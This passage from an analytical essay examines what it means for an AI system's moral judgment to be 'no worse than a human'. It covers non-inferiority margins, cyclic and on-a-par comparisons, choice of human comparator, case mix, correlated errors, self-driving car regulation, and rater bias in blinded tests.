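Regulators also disagree about whether side benefits should widen the margin. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with other advantages, such as being easier to tolerate. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft, assumed advantages can't widen the margin at the planning stage, though officials may weigh advantages the trial has demonstrated when they decide on approval, and meeting the margin doesn't guarantee approval. The European approach seems safer for AI systems, because developers nearly always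 expect their product to be cheaper and more convenient, and could use that expectation to excuse almost any shortfall.

Researchers often take their margins from earlier studies. Willems and colleagues found only one trial protocol in their search that gave clinical grounds for its margin. The others cited earlier studies or gave no reason. They also cite a review of 67 trials that counted deaths, alone or with other outcomes, in which margins ranged from 0.4% to 19%. European regulators wrote in 2005 that it is "very difficult to justify a non-inferiority margin of any size" for treatments that prevent death. But Willems and colleagues point out that too narrow a margin protects the existing treatment and whoever profits from it. A margin of zero would similarly keep human carers in place even where their advantage was trivial and the machine would bring real benefits.

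They would give patients a say in the margin, and patients may be stricter than researchers. Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023), in *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*, asked 401 US adults about trials that allow a new antimicrobial drug to be 10% less effective than existing ones. Just over half (51.1%) said they would not take part. The rest wanted other clear benefits and their doctor's recommendation. The respondents weren't ill, and sick people may see it differently. But a hospital that adopts the human-level bar to avoid an argument about ethics will still have to argue about M, preferably with the people who would bear the shortfall.

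### Three answers that beat each other in a circle

Even with a well-chosen margin, an AI system that is "non-inferior" to its predecessor may not be "non-inferior" to people, even if the predecessor was. Suppose human carers miss 10 strokes in every thousand cases, and the margin allows 3 more. The first AI system misses 12 and passes. The second is tested against the first, misses 14 and passes too. If every new system misses two more than the one before, the fifth misses 20, twice as many as people do, although each system passed its own test. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, describes the same danger in medicine, where it is called "bio-creep". Testing every new system against human carers prevents it.

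That repair works because missed strokes form a single scale. Moral answers vary on several scales at once, and then comparisons can go in a circle. Say a daughter visits her mother every night, is exhausted, and asks for advice. Her brother doesn't visit. She gets three answers:

- AI A tells her to keep visiting all seven nights and not to mention how tired she is.
- The human, H, tells her to split six nights equally with her brother and to tell her mother, falsely, that the doctor suggested it.
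- AI B tells her to visit three nights, get her brother to do one, and tell her mother exactly why.

On care for the mother, the ranking is A, H, B, since she gets seven, six or four visits. On fairness between the siblings it is H, B, A. On honesty it is B, A, H, because B's advice is frank, A's leaves something out and H's includes a lie. Now settle each pair by the number of dimensions each answer wins:

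| Pair | Care | Fairness | Honesty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and H | A | H | A | A |
| H and B | H | H | B | H |
| B and A | A | B | B | B |

System A beats the human advisers, the human advisers beat system B, and B beats A. A hospital that applied the human-level bar would accept A and reject B, although B is the better of the two systems when they are compared directly. It could also replace its human advisers with A, A with B, and B with the human advisers, and each change would count as an improvement.

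Disagreement between raters can produce the same circle, but here a single rater who gives each dimension one vote is enough. The bar is still usable, because A beats H and B loses to H, so each system gets a definite verdict. But the circle means that "no worse than a human" can't be a position in a single ranking from worst to best, which is what people tend to imagine when they say that a system has reached human level.

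### Parity and the small improvement

Counting dimensions like votes is crude, and a thoughtful rater might just ask which answer is better overall. That can also fail, though less obviously. Suppose the daughter asks what to do about her mother, who has been still for two hours. A nurse, N, advises her to drive over and check. A system, S, advises her to respect her mother's wishes and phone in twenty minutes. The nurse's advice is safer, and the system's shows more respect. A rater may reasonably find neither better overall.

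Now improve the system slightly. S+ gives the same advice and adds the number of a neighbor who has a key. S+ is plainly better than S, but a rater who couldn't choose between S and the nurse probably still can't choose between S+ and the nurse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of this reasoning, the small-improvement argument, which runs as follows here:

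1. S is neither better nor worse than N.
2. S+ is better than S.
3. S+ is not better than N.
4. So S and N are not equally good. If they were, anything better than S would also be better than N.

S is therefore neither better than the nurse, nor worse, nor equally good. Some philosophers conclude that the two can't be compared at all. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues instead for a fourth relation beside "better", "worse" and "equally good", in which two things are "on a par". One of her examples is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks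 that one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Several philosophers have objected to this argument. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Chang also defends parity by elimination, arguing that these cases involve neither ignorance nor vagueness, yet none of the usual three relations holds.

If parity exists, the human-level bar is ambiguous in a way that mostly doesn't matter in drug trials. With a single number, such as a death rate, "not worse than" and "at least as good as" mean the same thing. With parity, they differ. S is not worse than the nurse, but it isn't at least as good either, because it is neither better nor equal. If the bar means "not worse," S and S+ both pass, although S is plainly worse than S+. A developer could remove the neighbor's number to save money, and the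 system would still pass.

The economist Amartya Sen's theory of choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "maximization", deals with part of this problem. On his view, a choice is justified if it is not worse than any alternative. If S, S+ and the nurse are all available, choosing S is not justified, because S+ is better. S meets the human-level bar only because that bar compares it with the human alone. Testers could therefore add a requirement that no available system be plainly better, meaning better in some respect and worse in none. They could apply this requirement without weighing safety against respect.

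The problem remains when the options arrive one at a time. A hospital using S+ might replace it with nurses, who are no worse, and years later replace the nurses with S, which is no worse than they are. Each decision was justified when the hospital made it, but the hospital ends up with something plainly worse than it started with. The encyclopedia illustrates the same problem with a person who switches between careers in music and law. The philosopher John Broome replies that people who reject an option should also regard themselves as having rejected anything worse. To follow this advice, the hospital would need to keep records of past systems and compare each candidate with them as well as with the nurses.

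Adding more raters and pairs narrows a test's 95% interval, but if two answers are on a par, it will not show which is better. Testers could look for parity by asking raters to compare S with the nurse, and then S+ with the nurse. If S and the nurse are equally good, most attentive raters should choose S+, because it is noticeably better than S. If they are on a par, the share who choose S+ may be hardly larger than the share who chose S. Such a small change would only suggest parity, since raters who differ in how they value safety and respect could also produce it.

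### Three ways to restore an order

The most direct reply to both problems is to fix weights for the dimensions in advance and add up the scores. In the example of the tired daughter, suppose first place on a dimension earns three points, second place two and third place one. With equal weights, A, H and B get the same total, so the circle becomes a three-way tie. With weights of 50% on care, 30% on fairness and 20% on honesty, the order is A, H, B, and A passes. With 20% on care, 50% on fairness and 30% on honesty, the order is H, B, A, and both machines fail. Any fixed weights give a consistent ranking, but whoever sets them decides which machines pass, and the bar was supposed to spare the hospital from deciding how much honesty matters compared with care. The weights would also have to hold across cases, although most people would weigh honesty differently in a chat about visiting hours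 than in a conversation about a cancer diagnosis.

Vetoes require less agreement. The testers list some grave wrongs, and any answer that commits one fails, whatever its other merits. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A veto on abandoning someone in obvious danger would be hard to dispute, but none of the three answers to the daughter is gravely wrong, so this veto leaves the circle intact. A veto on lying would break the circle by removing H, but H is the comparator, and without it "no worse than a human" has nothing to refer to. If the testers exempt humans from the veto, they are holding machines to an absolute standard instead of a human-level one. Vetoes on small risks also tend to override every other consideration. If any chance of death outweighs any amount of fuss, the system has to call an ambulance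 whenever someone takes a nap.

A third group of philosophers denies that parity exists and says that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle it. Broome defends such a view in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. His best-known argument for it depends on a principle about comparatives that has attracted many counterexamples, but Elson defends the vagueness view without that principle. *How It All Relates* rejects the principle and still concludes that one of the three usual relations always holds, though which one is sometimes indeterminate.

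On this view, every reasonable way of making "more moral" precise ranks S+ above S, and they differ only in where they rank the nurse. "S is no worse than the nurse" may then be neither true nor false, but the hospital still has to decide whether to pass S. It can pass S if at least one reasonable ranking puts it no lower than the nurse, in which case S and S+ both pass again. Or it can require that every reasonable ranking does, which protects patients better but favors whoever already has the job, because the nurse couldn't pass the same test against S.

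Testers might skip the overall ranking and require the machine to be no worse on each dimension. This has the same bias towards the incumbent. In the case of the tired daughter, A fails on fairness and B fails on care and fairness, so the human adviser stays. But if either machine had been the incumbent, the human would have failed against it for telling the daughter to lie.

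## Which human, and how often humans get it wrong

The best argument for the human-level standard is that somebody has to decide anyway. If the care company doesn't let its system judge whether the woman in the chair is asleep, a carer will, and carers are sometimes wrong.

### The replacement argument

With its premises written out, this replacement argument runs as follows:

1. If the machine does not make these decisions, a particular human will.
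2. The machine would make them no worse than that human does.
3. Nothing else that matters gets worse when the machine takes over.
4. So nobody loses anything if the machine decides.

The argument holds even if humans judge badly. It is also a reply to the worry, which DeBaets reports, that humans often act in ways we might not accept from machines. If we reject a machine for acting in those ways, a person will go on doing the same.

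*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) summarizes a version of the argument for self-driving cars. In a 2017 report, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared policies that would allow the cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. It estimated that starting at 10% would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect cars, partly because early cars would collect the data engineers need to improve them. A machine that only equals humans saves no additional lives at first, so any benefit has to come from later improvement or lower cost.

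Cheap machines can make decisions that no human would otherwise have made, which makes "no worse than a human" harder to apply. Suppose a carer looks in twice a day and misjudges 5% of visits, which is one mistake every ten days on average. A system that checks every half hour with the same error rate will average more than two mistakes a day, and some of them will call an ambulance for someone who is napping. But nobody would otherwise have looked in during most of those half hours, so the system might still be an improvement.

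The premise that nothing else gets worse is easy to overlook because a test of judgment measures only judgment. For example, a carer who comes to check on someone may also make tea and notice that the fridge is empty, and the test wouldn't show that this help had been lost.

### Six candidates for the human

The replacement argument is about the human whom the machine would replace, but testers often use somebody else. To see how much this matters, suppose that six kinds of people judge the same hundred cases like that of the woman in the chair, and that an AI system gets ten of them wrong. The figures are invented:

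| Comparator | Wrong out of 100 | Does the AI pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 20 | yes |
| Nursing student | 15 | yes |
| The carer now on the night shift | 12 | yes |
| A competent carer, rested and attentive | 8 | no |
| Specialist nurse | 5 | no |
| The night carer, using an AI assistant | 4 | no |

Anyone who says that this system is "no worse than a human" is right, and so is anyone who denies it.

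Even the average adult is hard to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human abilities, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *GAIN* (2026) tests whether people and models follow a rule that fits the case badly, deviate from it or escalate the decision. Its human baseline comes from crowdworkers aged 23 or over with work experience, seven for each of 1,200 scenarios. It excluded students and full-time homemakers, which would be odd in a test about elderly parents, since many homemakers care for theirs.

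*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on which people the researchers sampled, often those who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators. It cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues of human baselines in AI evaluation, which documented small convenience samples, different test versions for humans and models, and missing uncertainty estimates. The paper proposes comparing models with the whole world's population instead. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is −log p to some base B. With B = 10, a question that one person in a hundred would get right has difficulty 2. Nobody can test the whole world, so a language model estimates p from the results of groups who did take the test.

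This would make "human-level" much more precise for arithmetic. It is difficult to apply to moral judgment, because p is the share of people who get a question right, and moral questions have no answer key.

"Average" can also mean either a typical person or the average of many people's answers, and these set very different standards. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how AI assistants had responded to users. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average rating at 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual workers agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. Individual raters get bored and misread things, and averaging cancels out much of the resulting error. A model can therefore be closer to the average rating than almost any individual rater is, which makes it a good predictor of that average but not necessarily a good judge.

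The blinded tests compared AI with undergraduates and a newspaper columnist, who are not the people care companies employ to sit up with the elderly. Using experts instead creates a different problem if testers choose which expert to compare against after seeing the results. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing AI experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and took the best attempt as the human baseline. It also paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. This is reasonable for testing whether AI can match the best human work, but it changes the standard from "no worse than an expert" to "no worse than the better of two experts on every task". If two experts each fail a tenth of tasks, independently of each other, the better attempt fails in only one task in a hundred, a rate neither expert achieves alone.

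The replacement argument best supports comparing a machine with the person it actually replaces. But under this standard, a care home with worse staff may install a worse machine. A manager who stops paying for training lowers the standard the machine must meet, and residents who already had the poorest care get the poorest machines. Each replacement leaves that home's residents no worse off, but it also lets the home treat its past neglect as the standard.

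Comparing the machine with a human who uses AI sets a higher standard, and it is increasingly the realistic comparison. Many carers already have a chatbot on their phone, so refusing to let a system decide alone no longer ensures that a human decides without AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task and let them use an assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. It compared them with an agent running on the same model, so it roughly measured what the person added. The agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. *TasteVal* let its experts use the same model to write code but barred them from using any AI to design experiments or interpret the results, which were the skills under test. A moral version might let a nurse use software to look up the woman's records but not to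 decide whether to call.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. Tests of moral judgment could adopt these requirements unchanged. This wouldn't settle which humans are the right comparison, but a hospital buying an AI system could at least see which humans it had been compared with.

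### Machines beside the whole range of human answers

People disagree on many moral questions, and measuring a model against any single human standard hides that disagreement. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) instead compared models with a crowd. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, they collected as many verdicts from a model as humans had given, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from humans.

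The best individual models, all from OpenAI, differed from the humans by 25 percentage points on average. Models' judgments mostly matched the forum's when nearly everyone there agreed, but the gap for OpenAI's models grew to about 34 points when the forum split close to evenly. If half the people think somebody behaved acceptably, a model with a 34-point gap would rate the behavior acceptable either 84% or 16% of the time.

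A single person would do worse on the same measure, so this gap does not show that the machine falls short of human level. Someone who thinks the behavior was wrong will presumably say so every time the researchers ask, which puts them 50 points from the crowd in an evenly split case. Whether the gap matters depends on how many people the machine replaces. One carer with firm views is normal, but if one system replaces every carer in a city, questions that carers used to answer differently will mostly get the same answer.

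Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and humans gave. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, with autonomy first. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, against 35.2% for the humans' top ten. To address this, the researchers prompted models with values drawn at random from those that people tend to mention on the topic. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%, and the models' answers varied more like a crowd's. But a care system that worked this way might phone one daughter and not another in identical circumstances because of the random draw, and few people would consider that better moral judgment.

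Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a better human sample and a simpler task. A nationally representative group of Americans had rated the wrongness of behavior in 116 short scenes, such as a girl taking the car after curfew against her father's orders. Kirgis had 21 models rate the same scenes. On average, the models rated unkindness, unfairness and coercion more severely than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and indecency less severely. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

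If "no worse than a human" means "close to the average American", those models were getting worse as they improved at nearly everything else. But a judgment can be far from the average without being wrong, and a person who took cruelty more seriously than most of their neighbors would also score badly. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the sizes of the gaps are probably out of date, but a smaller gap wouldn't by itself make a newer model a better judge.

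### An error rate beside the human one

Suppose the care company reports that its system fails to call for help in 5% of the cases where somebody needs it. That figure alone sounds like a reason to switch the system off, but if carers fail in 8% of such cases, it sounds like a reason to install it. Base-rate framing means presenting a machine's error rate beside the human base rate, the rate at which people get the same cases wrong. It is a fair correction when critics compare the machine with perfection, since perfection was never an available alternative.

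Figures for human error need as much scrutiny as figures for machine error. A British government consultation on self-driving vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions on British roads in 2020, but cars without human drivers wouldn't necessarily avoid 88% of collisions. Shariff and colleagues criticize a similar American figure of 94%. Other causes may have contributed to the same crashes, so removing the driver's mistake might not have prevented them, and machines can cause new kinds of crash.

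Pointing out how often humans err may not even persuade people. The consultation cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that messages about the safety features of automated vehicles worked better than messages about the errors of human drivers.

For moral judgment, the harder problem is finding the human error rate at all. Some errors are factual, and a hospital could count how often carers mistook a stroke for a nap, because doctors find out afterwards. But no scan can show whether a carer should have overridden a patient's wish to be left alone. Testers would probably ask a panel of experts and count disagreement with the panel as error.

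*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives a reason for caution about treating expert agreement as evidence of accuracy. Fifteen specialists predicted which of two versions of a web page had done better with real visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Yet they agreed with one another far more than chance would produce. Without the visitor results, the specialists would have looked like a reliable panel, and anyone who disagreed with them would have seemed mistaken. Ethicists may be much better at ethics than these specialists were at judging web pages, but their agreement alone wouldn't show it.

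### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Researchers have asked the public what "no worse than a human" should mean for driving, and most people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a news summary of a study in *Risk Analysis*, gives one early estimate in its title.

Shariff and colleagues investigated why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. In their first survey, of 1,745 Americans, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's argument would already allow the cars on the road. The median respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did. Most drivers can be safer than average if a few terrible ones cause many of the crashes, so the second survey, of 896 people,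 asked respondents to rank themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, which can't be true of half the population.

People who rated their own driving higher also demanded a safer self-driving car. This makes some sense under the replacement argument, because a very safe driver would be less safe after switching to a car that was only slightly safer than the average driver. But the questions were mostly about rides from companies like Uber, where the car would replace the company's driver, not the passenger. Respondents seem to have compared the car with themselves even when they wouldn't have been driving.

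In the third study, half of the 1,925 participants first read that most people wrongly think they are better than average. Their ranking of their own driving fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change. Overconfidence therefore probably isn't the main cause of those demands, even though more overconfident people tend to demand more of self-driving cars. Across the whole study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

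Participants were answering questions about imaginary rides, and the researchers ran the third study in 2018. The second survey may also have confused people, because its example described safety as a cut in the risk of death while the answer scale used rankings. But the results are evidence against the hope that the public will accept parity once they hear the human error rate. A daughter who is sure she would notice a stroke will want the system to be as good as she believes she is.

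### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses "careful and competent human drivers" as its comparator. It requires the government to write safety principles with the aim that authorized vehicles be at least as safe as those drivers, and that the roads be safer with these vehicles than without them.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three comparators:

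- a competent and careful human driver;
- a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- the average human driver, whom the machine would have to beat overall.

According to the government's consultation, the careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or not trying. The Department for Transport says this is also the legal benchmark for human drivers. The law therefore holds the machine to the standard it already sets for people, which is higher than their average performance. This is close to the fair play that Estrada found in Turing's lecture, and it avoids the problem with the night carer, since bad drivers don't lower the standard.

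A vehicle that drives as well as a careful human may not serve the Act's aim of safer roads overall. A robotaxi could meet that standard and still make travel more dangerous if its passengers would otherwise have taken a safer bus. According to the consultation, careful and competent vehicles are expected to improve road safety overall, which is likely if they mostly replace average drivers.

At six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, held for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), participants found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. Many drivers thought that most people already qualified, while many non-drivers, who often felt unsafe on the roads, disagreed. When participants looked at descriptions of road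 incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. On that reading, any crash proves that the machine fell short, and the human standard becomes a demand for perfection. The researchers recommend telling people that the benchmark is the standard of "the very best drivers", which is much stricter than "better than average".

The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. The British draft instead lists ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It sets no numerical target, because trials are too small to produce statistically significant crash figures and because safety differs between types of road.

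None of this is fully in force. The consultation was open until September 9, 2026 (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it before the government can authorize any vehicle under this part of the Act. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on May 15, 2026. But Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported in September that no operator had completed even the scheme's first stage in London. Uber and the British company Wayve launched a service there that month with a licensed driver in every car.

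A care regulator could copy the British approach to self-driving cars and require an AI to do as well as a careful and competent human carer. But driving has the Highway Code and a test that millions of people have passed, while nobody has written down how much a competent carer should fuss over someone. The regulator would have to decide how to weigh safety against respect for the person in order to define competence.

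### The share of hard cases

Even after we choose which human to compare an AI with, the verdict can depend on the mix of hard and easy cases. Suppose humans get 30% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones wrong, while an AI gets 20% and 5% wrong. The AI has the lower overall error rate only if enough of the cases are hard.

| | Hard cases | Easy cases | Total if half are hard | Total if one in ten is hard |
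|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 2% | 16% | 4.8% |
| AI | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 6.5% |

If h is the share of hard cases, humans err in 2 + 28h percent of all cases and the AI in 5 + 15h percent. In a test with equal numbers of easy and hard cases, the AI therefore errs less often than humans, at 12.5% against 16%. In a job where one case in ten is hard, it errs more often, at 6.5% against 4.8%. The two are level when h is 3/13, or about 23%. Test designers prefer dilemmas because they learn little from easy cases, but most of a carer's decisions are easy, such as whether to let a sleeping woman sleep. A test made up of dilemmas would therefore overstate how well this AI would do in that job compared with a human.

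With these figures and one hard case in ten, leaving the hard cases to humans and the routine ones to AI, as people often suggest, gets 7.5% of cases wrong, which is worse than using either alone. Giving the AI the hard cases and humans the easy ones gets only 3.8% wrong, but this works only if somebody can tell the hard cases from the easy ones in advance. Some cases are hard because they look easy, such as a stroke that looks like a nap.

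The case mix can mislead even more if the machine and the humans face different cases. For example, a machine might get 35% of hard cases and 6% of easy ones wrong, which is worse than humans on both. If a company uses it only where one case in twenty is hard, its overall error rate is about 7.5%. Humans whose cases are half hard have an error rate of 16%, so the machine looks about twice as good as they are.

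Regulators of self-driving cars already have to decide which human drivers to compare them with. The British consultation cites research by the American company Waymo, whose cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee said it was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex road network. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, argues more generally that direct comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be largely ineffective until automated vehicles are as widespread as human drivers on every type of road. Under the draft British principles, human data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

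Testers of moral judgment can do the same by reporting hard and easy cases separately and then weighting them by how often they come up in the job. If a machine is no worse than humans on every kind of case, it is no worse on any mix of them. Otherwise, a pass applies only to the mix used in the weighting, and the company should check whether that mix has changed.

### Two carers and two copies

Two machines can be much worse than two humans even if each machine is no worse than the human it replaces on the same cases, because the machines may be more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a carer misjudges 5% of cases, and a colleague who gives a second opinion also misjudges 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. If they are replaced by two copies of a model that is also wrong 5% of the time, and the copies always make the same mistakes,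 both are wrong in 5% of cases, which is twenty times as many.

Real carers aren't fully independent either, since they may have had the same training and read the same note on the door. If two judges each err with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 5%, this ranges from 0.25% if their errors are independent to 5% if they are perfectly correlated. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* found a correlation of 0.54 among its fifteen web specialists, which would give about 2.8%. By its calculation, the fifteen were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts, and sixteen votes from language models were equivalent to about two. On that task, a panel of people was no better protected against shared mistakes than a panel of machines, so the 0.25% figure shouldn't be assumed for carers without measuring how correlated their errors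 are.

Shared errors also cluster in time. Suppose the same unfamiliar kind of case arises in a thousand flats during one heat wave. A thousand independent carers with a 5% error rate would make about 50 mistakes, and hardly ever more than 75. A thousand copies of one model might all get it right or all get it wrong. If the chance that they all get it wrong is 5%, the expected number of mistakes is still 50, but an ambulance service that can cope with 50 late calls may not cope with a thousand.

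Errors can also be concentrated on particular people. A system with an average error rate of 5% might be wrong half the time about the tenth of clients whose speech is slurred from an earlier stroke, and never wrong about anybody else. If every carer is a copy of the same system, those clients can't avoid the errors by asking for a different carer. For roads, the British draft includes a principle against any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

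Defenders of the replacement argument reasonably reply that shared errors are easier to correct. Once engineers find the mistake about slurred speech, one update can fix every copy, whereas retraining a thousand carers would take years and some wouldn't change. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a second copy of the model is unlikely to. A company that replaces its carers should therefore measure how often the system and its checker are wrong about the same cases, and keep some checkers who make different kinds of mistakes.

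## The effect of knowing or guessing who answered

Tests of moral judgment mostly rely on ratings, which may change when raters know or believe that a machine, or a person, wrote the answer. The source effect is the size of that change. Blinding is meant to prevent it, but raters can still guess who wrote the answer.

### How a guess gets into a blinded rating

Suppose a rater reads two unlabeled answers to the daughter who is worried about her mother. One begins, "That sounds really hard, and it makes sense that you feel torn." The rater has read many chatbot replies, decides this is another, and gives it a slightly lower mark than she would have if she thought a nurse had written it. The test is still formally blinded, because nobody told her who wrote the answer.

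A simple model shows how much this can distort the result. Let A be the average rating that the AI's answers would get if raters never thought about the source, and H the same for the human's answers. Raters identify the source correctly with probability p, and they take b points off any answer they believe an AI wrote. Then:

- The AI's answers lose b points whenever raters recognize them, so they average A − pb.
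- The human's answers lose b points whenever raters mistake them for an AI's, so they average H − (1 − p)b.
- The observed gap is the difference between the two, which is (A − H) − b(2p − 1).

With p at 0.7 and b at 10 points on a 100-point scale, the AI loses 7 points on average and the human loses 3, so the distortion is 4 points. An AI whose answers are really 3 points better than the human's would score 1 point lower.

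If raters can only guess at random, p is 0.5 and the distortion disappears, however much they dislike machines, because they take as many points off the human as off the AI. The distortion depends on how much more often they suspect the AI's answers than the human's. The test by Aharoni and colleagues therefore looks fairly safe, since only 2.5% of its raters suspected an AI before somebody mentioned one. If that figure is accurate, the distortion was at most 2.5% of b, or a quarter of a point if b is 10.

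The same formula works when raters pick the better of two answers, with b measured in percentage points of preference. An AI exactly as good as the human would then win 46% of pairs instead of 50%. To have an 80% chance of meeting a 5-point margin, it would need about 19,500 pairs instead of 785. With a 3-point margin, it would nearly always fail a large test, because the margin is smaller than the 4-point distortion and adding pairs reduces only random error.

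The model assumes that b is the same for every answer, and that a rater's guess about the source doesn't depend on what she thinks of the answer. Both assumptions may be wrong, and the second is a problem in the most direct study of guessing.

### Agreement with answers that people took for a machine's

Garcia and colleagues ran a larger experiment with unaltered answers before they tried adding typos to a model's answers. They used 60 scenarios of three kinds. Some had no moral stakes, such as whether to buy a computer now or wait for a promotion. Others were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push somebody off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people and two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 era, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, answered yes or no to each scenario and gave a short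 justification.

The 153 evaluators each read about 45 of these answers, some from people and some from one of the two models, and knew that both kinds were included. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, with a small bonus for being right, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. At those rates, 2p − 1 is 0.28 and 0.42, so between about a quarter and two fifths of any markdown would remain despite the blinding.

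Evaluators agreed more with answers actually written by people in the scenarios without moral stakes, about equally with human and AI answers in impersonal dilemmas, and more with AI answers in personal dilemmas, though this last difference was statistically significant only for the newer model. When the researchers pooled the two models, evaluators agreed less with answers they thought the AI had written in all three kinds of scenario. However, the researchers found no significant effect of belief for the newer model in personal dilemmas. When they disguised the older model's answers, evaluators recognized them less often but still agreed less with answers they thought were a machine's.

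People tended to prefer the AI's answers about pushing somebody off a bridge, but they also tended to agree more with answers they credited to humans. Garcia and colleagues explain the second tendency as favoritism towards one's own group. That may be right, but they didn't randomize what people believed about who wrote each answer, so disagreement could have caused people to guess that an answer came from an AI. Someone who reads a justification she finds cold or stupid may conclude that a machine wrote it.

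Suppose evaluators have no bias against AI and agree with 60 answers out of 100. They guess "human" for 60% of the answers they agree with and for 40% of the others. They then agree with 69% of the answers they attribute to humans (36 of 52) and 50% of those they attribute to AI (24 of 48), a 19-point gap even though b is zero. A tester who mistook this gap for b, and used the formula with p at 0.71 to correct for it, would wrongly add about 8 points to the AI's score.

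Another explanation is that the same wording led evaluators both to guess that a machine had answered and to disagree with the answer. Words like "lives" and "save", which suggest weighing costs against benefits, were associated with disagreement. In the disguised answers, they also led evaluators to suspect a machine. Evaluators who dislike such reasoning and expect it from computers would produce this pattern even if they never marked an answer down for its source. (The models were no more inclined than the human writers to sacrifice one person for several.) The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about p but not much about b.

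### Telling some people and not others

Researchers can test how knowing the source of advice affects people's judgment of it by randomly choosing whom to tell. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, did this with 642 people and 20 letters to Appiah's column. The New York Times published all the letters after GPT-4 came out, which makes it less likely that the model had already seen his replies. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of his other replies to imitate, so that the styles would match. In an earlier pilot by the same team, none of the raters knew whether Appiah or GPT-4 had written the advice.

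Each participant saw five letters. One group read only the letters and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. A second group read both pieces of advice with truthful labels and said which was more useful. A third group did the same without labels.

| Condition | People | Choices favoring the human |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any advice | 219 | 72.6% |
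| Advice with labels | 211 | 53.2% |
| Advice with sources hidden | 212 | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues preregistered two contrasts, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Both were statistically significant. People favored the human less after reading labeled advice than before reading any (p < 0.001), and less still when the sources were hidden (p = 0.005). Neither contrast tests whether people preferred the AI's advice to the human's when the sources were hidden.

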